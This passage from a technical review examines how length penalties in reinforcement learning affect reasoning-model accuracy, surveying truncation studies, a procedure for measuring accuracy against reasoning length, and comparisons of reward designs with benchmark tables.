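In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Wang and colleagues made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, without retraining the model. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 responses per question. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, from 73.8% to 74.8%. So at least one model was abandoning approaches that it could have finished. A length penalty might reduce this switching, or it might make the model abandon its best approach even sooner, and we can't tell which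 from the lengths of wrong answers.

### Cutting the same trace short

A stronger method is to cut a recorded reasoning trace at several points and have the model answer from each one. Any two cuts share the same question and the same reasoning up to the earlier cut, so neither the question's difficulty nor an unlucky start can explain a difference between their answers.

A simpler measurement, without any cutting, is to find the step where the right answer first appears. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, divide that step's position by the total number of steps. They tested three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that over half of the responses continued well past the right answer. In one example, the model reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. But this measure includes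 only responses that ended up correct. The model can't tell in advance that its first answer is right, and the same checking may catch errors in other responses.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, recorded 16 reasoning traces per question from each of six models, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at every cut. They found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below the peak.

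| Benchmark | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Share of tokens after the peak | Drop from peak to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |

In the MATH-500 row, most of the tokens come after the peak and accuracy barely changes, which fits the usual picture of overthinking. The large drops on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench call for more caution, because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates makes the peak look too high. If the true accuracy were 50% at every point in a trace, and 16 answers were sampled at each of about 32 cuts, the best cut would still score about 75% by luck, and the trace would seem to lose 25 points. When Guan and colleagues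 used four answers per cut instead of 16, the average drop rose from 9.03 to 11.07 points, and the share of tokens after the peak rose from 64.3% to 74.7%. Both would probably fall further with more than 16 answers.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) handle this noise better in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, an audit of methods for ending reasoning early. They cut reasoning traces at random positions and sampled eight answers at each cut. For each trace, they fitted the closest accuracy curve that never falls, then simulated the apparent drops that chance would produce if that curve were true. In the real traces, the average drop from an earlier cut to a later one was about 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain, and 3.55 points larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These averages cover all pairs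 of cuts, so they aren't directly comparable with the nine-point figure. The results show that extra reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, though average accuracy still rose with more reasoning.

The risk also depends on the task. The audit measured how often later answers were wrong after an earlier cut in the same trace had produced a right one. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.8% on AIME 2026 and 13.3% on GPQA Diamond. For Google's Gemma 4 E4B, it was 9.6% on AIME 2026, so one model may keep its right answers much more reliably than another even on the same contest.

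Nguyen and colleagues sorted the failures of the stopping methods on two models and found that most methods stopped too early, before the model had a reliable answer, more often than too late, after it had lost one. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning and 38.1% with none. It scored 77.3% with DEER, a method that stops when the model seems confident in a trial answer.

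Guan and colleagues calculate that stopping every trace at its own best point would match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the token budget. One limit per question, shared by all its traces, would need 35.0%. These estimates use the answer key and benefit from the same lucky peaks, and the three practical methods they tested all did worse than the corresponding ideal. Even so, the gap between the two percentages suggests that much of the saving depends on judging how a particular attempt is going. If a reward teaches a model only a typical length for each kind of question, the model would miss that part of the saving.

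### Training the same model to different lengths

Cutting a trace short shows when the model's current reasoning stops helping, but a trained model may learn to do the same work in fewer words. Training for brevity could therefore hurt performance less than the cuts suggest, or more if the model learns to skip useful checks. Researchers have to train several copies of the model with different length penalties to measure the effect.

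Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* with three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Within each model and type of task, every copy had the same training data and number of steps, and one copy, the control, had no length penalty. In many comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalized copy of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the control scored 19.5% at over 12,000.

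On AIME 2025, by contrast, the same model's accuracy rose with length across almost the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 27.4% to 35.6%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that this contest, the hardest of their four mathematics tests, needs more reasoning than even their longest-reasoning copies produced. A developer who tested only on AIME 2024 would conclude that the penalty improves the 4-billion-parameter model. But each setting appears to be a single training run and each contest has 30 questions, so the exact length at which accuracy peaks is uncertain.

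The study also measured how often the most common answer to a question was correct, using 64 responses per question on the AIME contests. This share usually kept rising with length even after the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or fallen. An invented example with two questions shows how this can happen. A model that reasons briefly gets the first right in 60 of 64 attempts and the second in only 4, so its average accuracy is 50%. A model that reasons longer gets each right in 30 of 64 attempts, with its wrong answers scattered among many values, so its average is 47%. But its most common answer is right on both questions, while the brief model's is right on only one.

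So the longer-reasoning model can solve more of the problems, but less consistently. Someone who reads a single response may be better off with the shorter-reasoning model, while someone who samples many responses and takes the most common answer may prefer the longer-reasoning one.

Some of the longest responses might never have ended without a token limit. When Nohara and colleagues raised the limit for the smallest model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, most of the responses that had hit the old limit also hit the new one. A length penalty that eliminates endless responses does no harm, so they are worth counting separately before concluding that long reasoning makes a model less accurate.

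Reasoning may not help on some tasks. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes experiments on a dataset of over 23 million logic statements. Reasoning traces helped when a task had many varied problems with only a few steps each, but hurt when the problems were similar and needed long chains of steps. On the latter tasks, models that answered directly scored up to 50 percentage points higher.

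In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must track an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. They attribute the failures to extended reasoning, but puzzles with more moves are also harder, which confounds the comparison. A more useful finding is that prompting models to reason for longer changed accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Models scored 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could use software tools. On such tasks, giving the model a tool may help more than adjusting its length reward.

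### How to measure the curve

The following procedure adapts the random-cut test from the early-stopping audit. The eight answers per cut come from the audit, and the other sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Start with the model before any length-shaped training, and about 60 questions with checkable answers that it is unlikely to have seen before. Sample 16 full responses to each question and sort the questions by pass rate, for example above 80%, between 20% and 80%, and below 20%.

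2. Record four new full traces per question, and keep those that end in a wrong answer or reach the token limit. New traces prevent the same lucky responses from deciding both a question's difficulty group and the shape of its curve. One trace isn't enough, because Guan and colleagues found that the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average between two traces for the same question.

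3. Cut each trace at ten random positions, as well as at the very start and the natural end. Random positions matter because a stopping rule chooses moments when the model already seems ready to answer. Moving each cut to the nearest blank line avoids interrupting a calculation halfway through.

4. At each cut, keep the trace up to that point, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and sample eight answers. The share that are right is the estimate of $p(L)$ for that trace. Its standard error can be as high as 18 percentage points, so only averages over many traces are reliable.

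5. Check whether the model went on reasoning in its answer, and record how many tokens it used.

6. For each difficulty group, average the results and plot them against the number of tokens kept. When a trace ends, carry its final accuracy forward to all greater lengths. If finished traces drop out instead, only the longest and usually hardest ones remain on the right of the plot, and the curve may fall for that reason alone.

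7. If the curve seems to fall after a peak, use four of the eight answers to locate the peak and the other four to measure its height. This prevents a lucky result from counting twice.

With these numbers, the test needs about 1,200 full traces (960 to sort the questions and 240 to cut) and about 23,000 answers. For questions with short answers, most of the compute goes into generating the traces, because the model only has to write a few tokens after each cut. Code takes more compute because every answer is a whole program.

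Step 5 is necessary because adding the marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for reappearing reasoning markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early cuts and about 20% of Gemma 4 E4B's, but almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The word search is crude, since an ordinary answer can also contain "actually".

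Reasoning that continues in the answer can make a curve look better than it should. If a model keeps 500 tokens of its trace and then writes another 1,500 tokens of working in its answer, a correct result is weak evidence about $p(500)$. Discarding such answers would create a different bias, because the model may be more likely to continue when it is unsure. It is better to set a tight limit on the answer and count any unfinished answer as not ready. The audit allowed 20 tokens for trial answers outside programming. Plotting a second curve with a generous limit, against all the tokens used, shows how much the choice of limit matters.

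When a model answers correctly after its reasoning is cut short, it may also have guessed or remembered the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score how well the shortened reasoning supported each answer, and most stopping methods lowered the score even for correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed, accuracy at the very start of the trace shows how many the model can get right without reasoning.

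### An easy curve and a hard curve

The table below uses invented numbers to compare the two versions of the polygon problem. The easy version has an irregular polygon, where the shortcut works, and the hard version has a regular polygon. Each percentage is an average over five traces with eight answers each. The easy traces end at 4,000 tokens, so later entries in the table repeat their final accuracy.

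| Tokens kept | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0% |
| 500 | 85% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 10% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 95% | 60% |

On the easy version, accuracy stops rising after 1,000 tokens, so a penalty could remove three-quarters of the reasoning without lowering accuracy. The extra tokens might still affect the model's confidence, which needs a separate test.

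The hard curve is also nearly flat at first, but for a different reason. The first 8,000 tokens raise accuracy by only ten percentage points because the model uses them to sort the crossings it needs for its final count. A developer who stopped measuring there would miss the 50-point gain from the next 8,000 tokens and might call the first 8,000 overthinking. The curve is still rising at 16,000 tokens, so the optimal length may be above the current limit, and the developer should repeat the test with a higher one. If accuracy had stayed at zero however long the model reasoned, as it would for a question with no answer, the extra tokens would have been wasted.

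In the payoff comparison from the previous section, a penalty of 0.00002 per token on every response would favour stopping at 1,000 tokens on the easy version and finishing the hard version. A penalty of 0.0001 per token would favour giving up on the hard version immediately.

An average over both versions could hide a large drop in accuracy on the hard one. Suppose a benchmark has nine questions like the easy version for every one like the hard version. Cutting off reasoning at 2,000 tokens on every question would lower the overall score only from 91.5% to 86%, while accuracy on the hard questions would fall from 60% to 5%.

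## Choosing a length reward that leaves room for hard problems

An ideal length reward would cut the wasted reasoning on the easy polygon problem without shortening the reasoning on the hard one. Its designer has four main choices: which responses to penalize for length, what length to compare them with, how much to reduce the penalty on hard problems, and when in training to introduce it. Researchers have trained models with most of these options, but they usually report only accuracy and token counts.

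### Which responses to charge

Moonshot's reward for Kimi k1.5 charges wrong responses as well as right ones. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, write its length term as

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{l_i - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

where $l_i$ is the length of the response, and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in its group. A right answer earns $\lambda_i$ on top of its usual reward. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short, but loses up to 0.5 if it is longer than the midpoint between the two lengths.

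When Yuan and colleagues used this term from the start of training on logic puzzles, responses quickly collapsed to very short lengths and accuracy became unstable. They attribute this to lost exploration, since long failed attempts lose reward and the model therefore makes fewer of them, leaving it fewer chances to discover a method that works. Applying the length term only to correct answers, and taking the shortest and longest lengths from those answers alone, prevented the worst of the collapse.

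Many later designs make the same restriction, including the one in *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a 3-billion-parameter model.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes another option, a cosine reward with separate values for right and wrong answers. The developer sets the reward for each kind at zero length and at the maximum length, and a cosine curve gives the values in between. The developer can therefore favour short right answers over long ones and long wrong answers over short ones, so that a short wrong answer gets the lowest reward. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, response length and training accuracy were steadier with the cosine reward than with the ordinary one. But favouring long wrong answers also rewards the model for padding attempts that have no chance of success.

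### What a plain penalty did to easy and hard tests

Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty doesn't by itself protect accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested the plain penalty from their analysis, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward for right answers only. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 past questions from the AIME and AMC mathematics contests. Their control had no length term. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

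| | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | | | | |
| Starting model | 81.2% (1,683) | 85.0% (4,662) | 71.8% (7,945) | 21.9% (12,158) |
| Control | 85.1% (1,921) | 86.1% (4,166) | 76.1% (6,953) | 25.0% (11,202) |
| Plain penalty | 76.1% (421) | 84.3% (3,069) | 74.5% (5,336) | 23.3% (10,160) |
| 4,000-token cutoff | 83.2% (1,138) | 85.5% (3,235) | 72.8% (5,107) | 25.2% (8,879) |
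| TLMRE | 84.3% (1,826) | 85.5% (4,209) | 72.2% (7,319) | 25.0% (11,465) |
| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 86.2% (3,248) | 76.3% (5,556) | 26.5% (9,616) |
| **DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview** | | | | |
| Starting model | 86.9% (1,700) | 90.1% (3,093) | 81.7% (4,993) | 31.1% (8,301) |
| Control | 87.2% (1,424) | 89.5% (2,843) | 82.3% (4,468) | 30.8% (7,994) |
| Plain penalty | 77.2% (224) | 89.1% (2,036) | 79.4% (3,226) | 27.5% (6,437) |
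| 4,000-token cutoff | 87.1% (1,433) | 89.2% (2,641) | 81.3% (4,179) | 30.8% (7,044) |
| TLMRE | 86.4% (785) | 89.3% (2,324) | 79.1% (3,734) | 29.2% (6,879) |
| DDCA | 86.9% (672) | 88.8% (2,082) | 83.2% (3,515) | 29.8% (6,109) |

DDCA, Peng and colleagues' own method, weakens the length penalty on questions the model often fails. They credit TLMRE to Su and Cardie, but the initials match the title of Arora and Zanette's paper, so TLMRE is probably the penalty described earlier that compares the length of each right answer with the lengths of the other right answers in its group.

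The plain penalty lowered both models' accuracy more on GSM8K, the easier test, than on AIME 2025. Compared with the control, the first model's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1% on GSM8K and from 25.0% to 23.3% on AIME. The second model lost 10.0 points on GSM8K and 3.3 points on AIME. These results fit poorly with Peng and colleagues' own account, in which a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too weak on easy ones.

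The most likely reason is that the penalty removed far more of the reasoning on GSM8K. It shortened the first model's responses by 78% on GSM8K but only 9% on AIME, and the second model's by 84% and 19%. GSM8K problems are easy but still take a few steps. The second model kept almost all its accuracy at 672 tokens with DDCA but lost ten points at 224 tokens with the plain penalty, so some of the extra reasoning was useful.

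Group-relative training can explain why the cuts were so uneven. When every response to a question is right, dividing by the standard deviation scales up even a tiny length penalty to full strength, but on a question with many failures, training mostly rewards correctness. The model may therefore have learned to be extremely brief on anything that looked easy. Because the training set contained only contest questions, no reward would have corrected this habit when it began to cause mistakes on GSM8K.

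The AIME result may also understate the harm. A model that solves only a quarter of the questions has less accuracy to lose. As a share of the control's accuracy, the losses on the two tests are closer, at 11% on GSM8K and 7% on AIME for the first model and 11% on both for the second. Shorter responses are also less likely to hit the AIME limit of 16,384 tokens, which could offset some of the harm. The first model's loss of 1.7 points on AIME is only about eight of 480 responses.

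The penalty may not be the only cause of these losses. Peng and colleagues trained the plain-penalty version with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. They trained the control with RLOO, a related method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A plain penalty might have done less harm on easy questions under RLOO.

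Accuracy sometimes falls more on harder problems than on easier ones. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* shows a drop from 77.5% for the long-reasoning version to 60.8% for the short-reasoning one on AIME, but only from 96.2% to 94.6% on MATH-500, though Moonshot used other shortening methods besides the length penalty. On Yuan and colleagues' logic puzzles, Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered accuracy from 82% to 76% with two characters and from 70% to 51% with eight. Developers therefore need to check both easy and hard problems.

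Peng and colleagues' table also shows why a control matters. Under the plain penalty, the first model lost only 0.4 points on average from its starting point and improved on AIME, but it scored 3.5 points below the control on average. The paper's combined score for accuracy and efficiency doesn't reflect this gap, because it measures both relative to the starting model. On that score, the plain penalty ranks slightly above the control, at 0.25 to 0.23.

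### What length to compare with

A fixed penalty per token is largest on problems that need long solutions. Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same problem. At $\alpha$ = 1, the strongest setting Nohara and colleagues tried, a correct answer of average length earns half the full reward.

Results for this penalty vary widely. If TLMRE is the same method, it saved no tokens compared with the control on Peng and colleagues' first model, and shortened the second model's responses by 18% with a loss of 1.5 points. Yuan and colleagues found much greater harm in one of their mathematics experiments, where average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 47.2% to 35.5% as responses became half as long. The two studies used different penalty strengths and training setups, so the formula alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy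 a model will lose.

A comparison within the group also depends on which correct responses the group contains. If one response reaches 444 by a lucky guess after 400 tokens, every careful solution looks long by comparison.

#### Cutoffs

A cutoff gives no reward to responses over a limit and doesn't compare responses with each other. *ThinkPrune* tightens the limit in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. *DLER* uses a single limit, usually 4,000, and changes other parts of the training. The table gives their results on AIME 2024 before and after training, which for ThinkPrune means after all three stages.

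| Starting model | Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | ThinkPrune | 29.4% → 27.1% | 15,484 → 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | ThinkPrune | 40.3% → 36.5% | 9,463 → 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | ThinkPrune | 78.8% → 72.5% | 13,822 → 7,631 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | DLER | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | DLER | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 |
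| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | DLER (6,000-token limit) | 66.4% → 63.5% | 9,899 → 3,867 |

*DLER* argues that accuracy losses come from poor optimization, not the simple penalty, and identifies three problems. First, a tight cutoff makes rewards noisier, which distorts the advantages when training divides by each group's standard deviation. Second, a safeguard that limits how far each update can change the model tends to block changes to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Third, at the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the questions earn zero, mostly because they run past the limit.

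The recipe therefore normalizes rewards across the whole batch, loosens the safeguard, and replaces questions whose responses all earn the same reward. In one comparison, changing only the normalization raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about three points with responses of similar length. When the researchers combined the recipe with several other length penalties, none gave both higher accuracy and shorter responses than the simple cutoff, so the choice of penalty only traded accuracy against length.

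This is good evidence that optimization matters, but it doesn't show that the cutoff is harmless. The researchers compared their models with the starting points, not with copies given the same improved training without the cutoff. The two DeepSeek models had learned by imitating a larger model's responses, without reinforcement learning, so almost any reinforcement learning might have improved them. The stronger Nemotron model lost accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the public training data. They recovered the loss by merging part of the weight changes back into the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens per response.

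ThinkPrune's results are consistent with the same suspicion. Averaged over four benchmarks, the DeepSeek model gained 0.6 points, while DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B, both already trained with reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 and 3.2 points. Part of that loss was deliberate, because after each stage the researchers kept the version with the shortest outputs among those whose accuracy on earlier contests had fallen by no more than a tenth.

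For hard problems, the main weakness of a cutoff is that it can remove them from training. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and a problem always takes more, every response earns zero and the model learns nothing from it. DLER's sampling discards such questions until at least one response succeeds within the limit. After training with a 2,000-token limit, ThinkPrune's models still averaged over 5,000 tokens on AIME. The researchers take this as a sign that the models can still reason deeply, but training may have had little effect on problems they never solved within the limit.

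#### Target lengths

In L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), the prompt states a target length and the reward depends on how closely the model follows it, as in the INTELLECT-2 formula given earlier. This leaves room for hard problems if whoever sets the target knows which problems are hard. *DLER* tested L1-Max, a version that treats the target as a maximum, and found that it offered no better trade-off than a cutoff. Training with L1-Max also took more compute, because every response had to run to its natural end.

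#### Charging only what follows the first right answer

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, charge only for tokens after the right answer first appears in the response. If the final answer is right, the penalty is

$$\frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the total length and $L_{\text{first}}$ is the length up to that first appearance. If the final answer is wrong, there is no penalty. A full solution to the polygon problem that reaches 444 only at the end loses nothing, however long it took.

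On seven benchmarks, some fine-tuning on short correct responses followed by this method cut Qwen3-8B's average response from 8,295 tokens to 6,344, while accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0%. The same training made Qwen3-32B's responses 41% shorter, and its accuracy fell further, from 74.8% to 72.1%.

The penalty relies on an answer key, but the model can't use that key to test its first answer. Suppose it has an answer after 3,000 tokens and a check would take another 1,000. If the answer is right, the check lowers the reward by 0.25. If the answer is wrong, assume the check has a 50% chance of fixing it. The check then raises the average reward only when the model's confidence in its first answer is below about 67%. At 90% confidence, checking adds an average of 0.05 by fixing wrong answers and subtracts 0.225 by lengthening right ones, so training favours skipping the check. Rakotonirina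 and colleagues noticed that their trained model confirmed answers by a second method less often, and they warn that this may affect performance.

A model could also avoid the penalty by doing all its checking before it writes the answer, which would preserve the checks but save no tokens.

### How far to relax the charge on hard problems

The simplest way to relax the charge is to treat a long response as a sign of a hard problem. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give a right answer of length $L$ the reward

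$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

and a wrong one zero. With $\alpha$ = 4 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, shortening a right answer from 800 tokens to 400 adds 0.06 to its reward, while shortening one from 16,000 to 8,000 adds only 0.013. Under a fixed charge per token, the second change would be worth 20 times as much as the first.

Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K. With their powered penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.7% to 55.7%, and its responses became 29% shorter. With Arora and Zanette's penalty, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7%. On GSM8K, the powered penalty shortened the average response from 1,629 tokens to 218 and lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 90.1%, so the change in accuracy was again worse on the easier test. The comparison doesn't include a control trained without a length term.

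This reward treats a long answer to a hard problem the same as a padded answer to an easy one, so it is weakest where a response is already bloated. It also needs training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because in a group of right answers that division would undo the gentler treatment of long responses.

#### Using the pass rate

The pass rate is a more direct measure of difficulty, and group-relative training already provides it. DDCA gives response $i$ the advantage

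$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta\,\frac{n}{N}\left(f_i - \bar{f}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ is the advantage for correctness alone, $n$ of the $N$ responses are right, and $f_i$ increases with the response's length, following the same S-shaped curve as Arora and Zanette's. The average $\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$ covers only the other right answers, and the length term is zero for wrong ones.

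Without the factor $n/N$, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH stayed almost the same. This suggests the factor protects accuracy on hard problems, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate test by Peng and colleagues, the best of three values of $\beta$ gave 24.9% on AIME, below the 26.5% in their main results.

Pardinas and colleagues compared two versions of a length penalty on a larger model, with 15 billion parameters. The penalty was zero up to 14,000 tokens and rose steadily to 1 at the limit of 16,000. The first version applied it in full to every response. The second multiplied the penalty on right answers by the question's pass rate and left the penalty on wrong answers unchanged. If a question had a pass rate of 25%, a right answer of 15,000 tokens therefore lost 0.125 of reward under the second version, instead of 0.5.

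| | Fixed penalty | Scaled by pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.7% (11,100 tokens) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

The scaled version was more accurate on all four. To see where the gain on AIME came from, the researchers sorted the 30 problems by how often the model with the fixed penalty solved them. On the six it solved less than a quarter of the time, the scaled version raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. But almost any other model would look better on problems chosen because the first one did worst on them. Most of the overall gain on AIME came from five problems of medium difficulty.

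Without a control, this experiment can't show what harm either penalty did. Responses on MMLU-Pro were about half as long as the starting model's, but few could have been long enough to incur the penalty, so some other part of the training may have shortened them.

*DLER* uses a cruder version of the same idea, halving the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions that the model gets right at least half the time. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by another 10% on average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, even though harder questions kept the 4,000-token limit.

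#### Paying for longer reasoning

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, go further and reward longer reasoning on hard questions. If every response in a group is right, shorter responses get a higher reward, but if any is wrong, longer correct responses do. They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model that reasons by feeding its internal states back into itself instead of writing words.

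Reasoning still became much shorter. On grade-school problems, one version went from 6 steps to an average of about 1.8, with accuracy almost unchanged (49.7% to 50.1%). Another went from about 8.3 steps to 1.9 and lost over three percentage points of accuracy. Neither ever reasoned for longer than before this training, though the coefficient for longer reasoning was 1,000 times the one for shorter reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains this, since it would have scaled the tiny penalty back up to full strength whenever all the answers in a group were right. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the bonus for length was still small compared with the reward for being right.

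Even a stronger bonus would not help on problems the model never solves, because only correct answers receive it. On problems the model sometimes solves, it would also reward padding.

### Why the pass rate can't separate hard from impossible

A low pass rate shows that the model usually fails, but not whether more reasoning would help. Three questions could each have a pass rate of zero for a different reason: one needs 20,000 tokens under a 16,000-token limit, one leaves out a fact needed to answer it, and one has a misprint in its answer key. More tokens would help only with the first, but a rule based on the pass rate treats all three alike.

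Small groups can also make a solvable problem look impossible. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts will fail every attempt in a group of eight about 66% of the time, and every attempt in a group of 16 about 44% of the time.

The harm depends on how the reward treats wrong answers. If it penalizes length only in correct answers, a group of answers that are all wrong creates no pressure on length in either direction. But the model may learn from nearly impossible questions to make very long attempts at anything difficult, including questions with no answer. A reward that gives higher scores to longer wrong answers would train this behavior directly.

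In Pardinas and colleagues' results, scaling the length penalty by the pass rate made right responses to the six hardest AIME problems 1,493 tokens longer on average and wrong ones 4,780 tokens longer. About four in five responses to these problems were still wrong, so most of the extra tokens went into wrong responses. The extra tokens may be worth using to solve more of these problems, but they would achieve nothing on impossible questions.

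The pass rate can also be too high. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so a question that the model can't solve at all may seem only moderately hard.

Before training, a developer can reduce these problems by retesting questions that have a pass rate of zero, using a higher token limit or a stronger model. If more reasoning produces the right answer, the question is hard and the length reward should leave room for long reasoning. The developer then needs to check the remaining questions for errors and missing information. Some researchers reward a model for stopping once it finds that a necessary fact is missing, which a later section covers with the tests of abstention.

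### When to start charging

The same length reward can be harmful early in training and nearly harmless later. Yuan and colleagues note that Moonshot applied its reward only after the main reinforcement learning and warned that using it earlier could harm training. The reward made responses collapse when Yuan and colleagues used it from the start. When they instead added it after the main reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, accuracy was 82%, against 79% for a control without a length term, and the average response fell from 2,632 tokens to 763. The late version had an extra stage of training, which may account for its small gain.

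Waiting until the end to penalize length saves no compute during training, when generating long responses uses much of it. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a "lazy" penalty that applies only to correct answers. It exempts those within a set number of tokens of the shortest correct answer (200 for the logic puzzles), and it switches off when accuracy on the current batch of questions is more than a set amount below its best so far.

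| | Accuracy, logic | Tokens, logic | Accuracy, mathematics | Tokens, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Moonshot's reward, applied late | 82% | 763 | 46.8% | 1,678 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

The mathematics columns show results from DeepScaleR, the experiment with the longest responses. In two other experiments, the lazy penalty shortened responses by about 20%, while average accuracy fell by 0.1 points in one and rose by 1.7 points in the other. On the hardest logic puzzles, which have eight characters, accuracy rose from 70% to 87%. These results are some of the strongest evidence on any length reward, because the control had the same training without the length term.

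The restrictions on the length penalty seem to protect accuracy. Removing the tolerance around the shortest answer produced the shortest responses but lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the penalty was left on almost all the time. However, a tolerance of 200 tokens is very small for a problem that takes 14,000, so training on harder problems would probably require a wider one.

The accuracy switch only checks whether accuracy is close to its best so far, so a model that steadily solves 5% of its problems would pass. Accuracy over a whole batch can also hide losses on a few hard problems. If a tenth of the batch is hard and the model solves 40% of those problems, losing all of those correct answers would lower overall accuracy by only four points, which is within the five-point tolerance that Yuan and colleagues used for the logic puzzles. Tracking accuracy separately for each level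 of difficulty would reveal these losses.

Tightening a cutoff gradually is another way to give the model time to adapt. In *ThinkPrune*, DeepScaleR was 1.5 points more accurate when the cutoff dropped from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 in stages than when it went straight to 2,000, with responses of about the same length. Gradual tightening didn't help QwQ-32B, which scored 82.4% with it and 82.7% without.

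### The choices compared

| Choice | What speaks for it | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Charge every response | Saves tokens on failed attempts | Quick wrong answers; collapse to very short responses if used early |
| Charge only right answers | No reward for failing quickly | Long failures remain; severe cuts on easy questions |
| Favour long wrong answers over short ones | Keeps the model trying | Padding on hopeless attempts |
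| Fixed charge per token | Simple to set and explain | Falls hardest on long solutions |
| Compare with other right answers in the group | Adjusts to each question | A lucky short guess makes careful work look wasteful |
| Cutoff | Simple and cheap to train; works well with good optimization | Guessing at the limit; the longest problems drop out of training |
| Target length in the prompt | Lets the user ask for more reasoning | Length follows the target instead of the problem |
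| Charge only after the first right answer | The search for an answer costs nothing | Fewer checks once the model has an answer |
| Smaller charge on longer responses | Needs no measure of difficulty | Padding passes for difficulty |
| Smaller charge at low pass rates | Protects problems the model sometimes solves | Impossible questions get more room too |
| Reward longer reasoning at low pass rates | Could offset a habit of stopping early | Padding; no help on problems the model never solves |
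| Charge from the start | Cheaper training | Long attempts disappear before the model is good at them |
| Charge late, or only while accuracy is stable | Strong results against a control | Average accuracy can hide losses on rare hard problems |
| Tighten a cutoff in stages | Helped one small model keep its accuracy | The final limit may still be too tight |

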